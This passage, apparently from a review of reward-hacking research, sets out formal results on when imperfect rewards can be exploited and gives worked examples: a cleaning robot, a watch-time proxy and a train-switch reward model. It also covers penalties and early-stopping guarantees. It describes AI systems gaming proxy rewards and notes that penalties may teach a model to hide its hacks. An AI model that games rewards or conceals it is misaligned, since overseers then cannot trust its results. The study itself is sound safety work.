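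Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers by other means and adjust the training accordingly. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the decline. When a check reveals a hack, METR suggests repairing the scoring program instead of penalising the model, since a penalty may only teach it to hack less obviously. An audit can use a stricter program if somebody can write one. Otherwise it means paying people to read the answers, and verifiable rewards were attractive because they avoided that expense.

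## When any imperfect reward can be exploited: the formal results

Each of the formulas, reward models and verifiers described so far had its own fault, so a more careful designer might hope to avoid them all. The designer's reward would not have to be perfect, as long as an agent could never raise it by lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a reward exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

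They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is a policy's expected return. Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and no training run can gain proxy reward at the expense of true reward. This holds whatever path the training takes and whether or not it ever reaches the best policy.

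### A cleaning robot with three rooms

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 point to the owner, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] ignores the kitchen, but it is safe. A choice that scores higher on it must clean more of the other two rooms, which gains the owner at least 1 point. Leaving out the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so the owner is never worse off. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is not safe, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, by 1 point to 0, although the owner values cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 2.

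Wrong weights work in much the same way. If the rooms are really worth [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is unsafe, because it scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen at 1, when their true values are 2.5 and 3. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as their combined value is no more than that of any single thing that remains.

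The safe proxies are safe only if the robot never acts randomly. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy [1, 1, 0] ranks the first robot higher, at 0.5 to 0, although the second is worth more to the owner, at 1 to 0.5.

### Why chance removes the safe proxies

The expected return of any policy is

J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all situations s and actions a,

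where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions discounted. The return is therefore linear in these frequencies: taking an action twice as often doubles what it contributes. For the cleaning robot, the frequencies are just the probabilities of cleaning each room.

A policy that has the robot clean each of the three rooms half the time is the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in a cube. All policies with the same proxy return as this one lie on a plane through the point, and all policies with the same true return lie on another. If the planes differ, some change in policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For example, moving to (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) raises the return on the proxy [1, 1, 0] from 1.0 to 1.1 and lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1.4. If the planes coincide, the two rewards rank all policies in either the same order or exactly opposite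 orders, and the proxy is also hackable if the orders are opposite.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping preserves the ranking, so those changes are safe, but they don't correct or simplify the reward. Most of the proof shows that small changes in a policy's action probabilities can move the frequencies in every available direction.

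The theorem still applies if we assume the agent is competent. It covers the set of all policies with close to the highest proxy return, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. If the true reward is gradually changed into its opposite, two policies must tie before their order can reverse, and the reward at the first tie is unhackable without being equivalent to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this argument by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward ranks the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all the same. The proof shows that some safe proxy exists, but it doesn't help a designer recognise one.

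The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan in a simulated world. Even with the right reward, an agent can exploit the simulation's errors about the effects of its actions. This exploitation is harder to avoid because the guarantee for finite lists of policies no longer holds. But the paper does calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before these errors could reverse a comparison between policies by more than a chosen margin.

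### Possible is not the same as likely

A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny, or if no training run would move between the two policies. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically. A reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because some policy might solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

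Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimisation does harm in small environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Designers don't choose their rewards at random, so this is not an estimate for real projects, but it shows that calling a reward hackable is a much weaker claim than saying it will be hacked.

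Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then testing that policy before anyone relies on it. This advice is sensible, but it applies equally to written rewards because the theorem does not depend on where the reward came from. To choose between writing and learning a reward, a designer needs to know how large the errors are and how easily training will reach them.

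### Rewards that leave out something valuable

The loss can be very large when the proxy omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that compete for limited resources. A person wants more of every attribute, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the owner of a website that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimising a proxy that included any two of these four eventually did more harm than good.

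A smaller, invented version shows the conditions. Let w be watch time and h well-being, with a shared budget of w + h ≤ 10. The true value is −(0.5ʷ + 0.5ʰ), so each further loss of either does more harm than the last. The agent's reward is w alone.

| Watch time w | Well-being h | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

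Optimisation helps at first, because watch time starts too low, and then does more and more damage. The damage is unlimited only if well-being can fall indefinitely. If well-being can't go below 0, the true value never drops below about −1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also requires that, for any given value, the possible states worth at least that much form a bounded region. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The example in the table meets this condition, but it would not if the true value were w + h, because the agent could then move any amount from well-being to watch time and the total would stay at 10. Unlimited loss therefore depends on people needing some of everything, which seems realistic for many things they value.

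One remedy is to build an agent that leaves unchanged every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. That is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. Another is to update the proxy regularly so that it includes whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this helps if the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond. Fresh feedback in the Atari experiments worked on a similar principle. But the person has to notice which attribute has become scarce, and it may be one that nobody is measuring.

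The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI and argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the real goal. Developers can examine a reward model in a way that employers can't examine a performance measure, so they may be able to calculate in advance which qualities an AI system will neglect.

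A proxy can also include every relevant attribute and still get the trade-offs wrong. Neth, who discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), has criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only proxies that omit attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues took up this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but if it weights them wrongly, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

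This kind of damage is limited because the agent always ends up where it can't improve one attribute without reducing another. The worst outcome is therefore the worst of these efficient compromises. This fits the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which wrong weights caused harm less often than other flaws.

### A learned reward that is nearly always right

Cross and colleagues show why a learned reward model with few errors on its test data may not lead to a good policy. In their example, a controller sets two switches for two approaching trains, which crash if both turn.

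| Setting | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The learned reward is right about three of the four settings, but a controller that maximises it will always choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and a reward model that is wrong about only one of them, an error rate below 0.1%, could produce the same result.

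Cross and colleagues prove that in a world that varies continuously, such a proxy exists however strict the test is. Even if the designer allows only tiny errors in a tiny share of cases, some reward function will pass and still have its highest value exactly where the true value is lowest. They construct it by adding a very narrow spike to the true reward at the worst state. They say that this function isn't particularly natural, and that their result doesn't indicate how often training would produce one. The result rules out a guarantee based on average error alone, but it isn't a reason to expect disaster from an accurate reward model.

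A rare error in a learned reward becomes a common outcome when the model is applied to the behaviour that optimisation selects instead of the test data. Suppose that a controller with ten switches tries random settings and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The chance of a crash is about 1% if it tries 10 settings, 9% with 100, 62% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000, even though the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

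A simple inequality expresses the same point. If the average error on the data is ε, and the new policy reaches no situation more than c times as often as the data did, then

average error under the new policy ≤ c × ε.

A policy that imitates the data has a c close to 1, so a small ε guarantees a small average error. A controller that always picks the crash setting does so 1,024 times as often as random data would, so its c is 1,024. With ε at 1/1,024, the limit on its average error is 1, which rules out nothing. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies this problem for language models that generate several answers and keep the best-scoring one. Its guarantees depend on *coverage*, or how well the original model's answers already include the good ones.

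The error doesn't have to be rare or large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is right except that it gives a small reward for an intermediate step, a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, and an agent that reaches it must spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again. Pursuing the goal then earns less than 0.1 points per step, while waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5 per step. Learned rewards could easily contain this mistake, since the people who compared clips of Enduro tended to favour any progress towards passing a car.

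### When a penalty is enough

The usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model limits such exploitation, but how well it works depends on how likely very large errors in the reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, whose probability falls very quickly with size, from *heavy-tailed* ones, whose probability falls more slowly.

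In an invented heavy-tailed example, an error of x points has a probability of about 1/x³. The starting model makes an error of a million points with probability 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises this to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by 1,000 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.03. The other 99.9% of answers are unchanged, so users gain nothing. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, even a 10-point error is so unlikely that raising its probability to one in a thousand requires slightly more divergence and adds only 0.01 points to the average reward.

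Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty and be no more useful than the starting model. When the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty leads to more useful policies. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. But the true reward still fell in the experiments on overoptimisation, so the light-tailed result presumably doesn't cover systematic errors such as a preference for long answers.

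A more cautious alternative is to lower the score of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this improves on simply picking the highest-scoring answer, but only in a simplified model that the paper calls unrealistic.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

More optimisation of an imperfect reward can still improve the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four patterns the true reward can follow as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A designer who could see the true reward would stop at the best point. Karwowski and colleagues found a way to stop safely without seeing it, provided the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is.

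They treat each reward as an arrow in the space of frequencies and measure the angle between the two. At 0° the rewards rank all policies alike. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer considers possible. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

To see why, let φ be the angle between the proxy's arrow and the direction training is moving the policy. The true reward's arrow may be up to θ further from that direction. The true reward can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ. Here cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance, divided by the length of the proxy's arrow.

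Suppose the cleaning robot has time for only two rooms on average. The true reward is [1, 1, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], so the angle between them is about 55°.

| Point in training | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No time left | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At first the robot uses its spare time, and training moves straight along the proxy's arrow, so cos φ is 1. Once the spare time runs out, the robot can clean the attic and bedroom more often only by neglecting the kitchen, so training changes direction and cos φ drops to 0.58. This is below sin 55°, which is 0.82, so the rule stops training at exactly the right moment.

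If the designer had believed the angle was at most 30°, the threshold would have been 0.5 and training would have continued to the end. Overestimating the angle can also lose reward. If the kitchen were worth only 0.5 points, the same 55° limit would stop training at a true return of 1.75, although continuing would raise it to 2. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, stopping early prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential, and suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from a few expensive measurements of the true reward.

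### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues require less agreement between the rewards but a known starting point. The penalty they tested in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators comes from a theorem about a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward under a base policy. Under that policy, the proxy is a mixture of r parts true reward and √(1 − r²) parts unrelated error, if all three are scaled to the same spread. Moving to a new policy can change the average error by at most √χ², where χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Therefore, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove,

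true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r,

with both gains measured from the base policy in standard deviations.

Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 5, the true gain is at least 0.82. If the agent moves further away to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 20, the limit falls to −0.85 and the new policy may be worse than the old one. Liu and colleagues, who train against the worst reward with the given correlation, derive a tighter limit:

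true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

This gives 1.0 and −0.8 in the same two cases.

These results partly restore the value of low error in a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a reward model which predicts well on new behaviour from the base policy will be correlated with the true reward on that behaviour. Accuracy on the data therefore justifies limited optimisation, and greater accuracy justifies more.

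The guarantee applies only if the new policy avoids situations that the base policy never reaches. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward could be arbitrarily low in such situations without affecting the correlation. In their experiments, agents trained with the original method still entered some of these situations because the network meant to detect unfamiliar behaviour was undertrained.

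The guarantee also depends on how good the base policy is, because it only requires doing no worse than that policy. This is a much weaker requirement than the one Skalse and colleagues use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, a reward repaired with human comparisons is no longer hackable in this weaker sense. But if the base policy waters three tomatoes out of nine, an agent that waters four already meets the standard.

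Finally, the designer has to know r, and Liu and colleagues write that there is currently no principled way to choose it. The designer could estimate it by asking experts to score a sample of the base policy's behaviour and comparing their scores with the proxy's, but this would measure how well the proxy agrees with the experts. If the experts mistake a hovering robot hand for one grasping a ball, and the proxy has learned the same mistake, the estimate of r will be too high and the calculation will permit too much optimisation.
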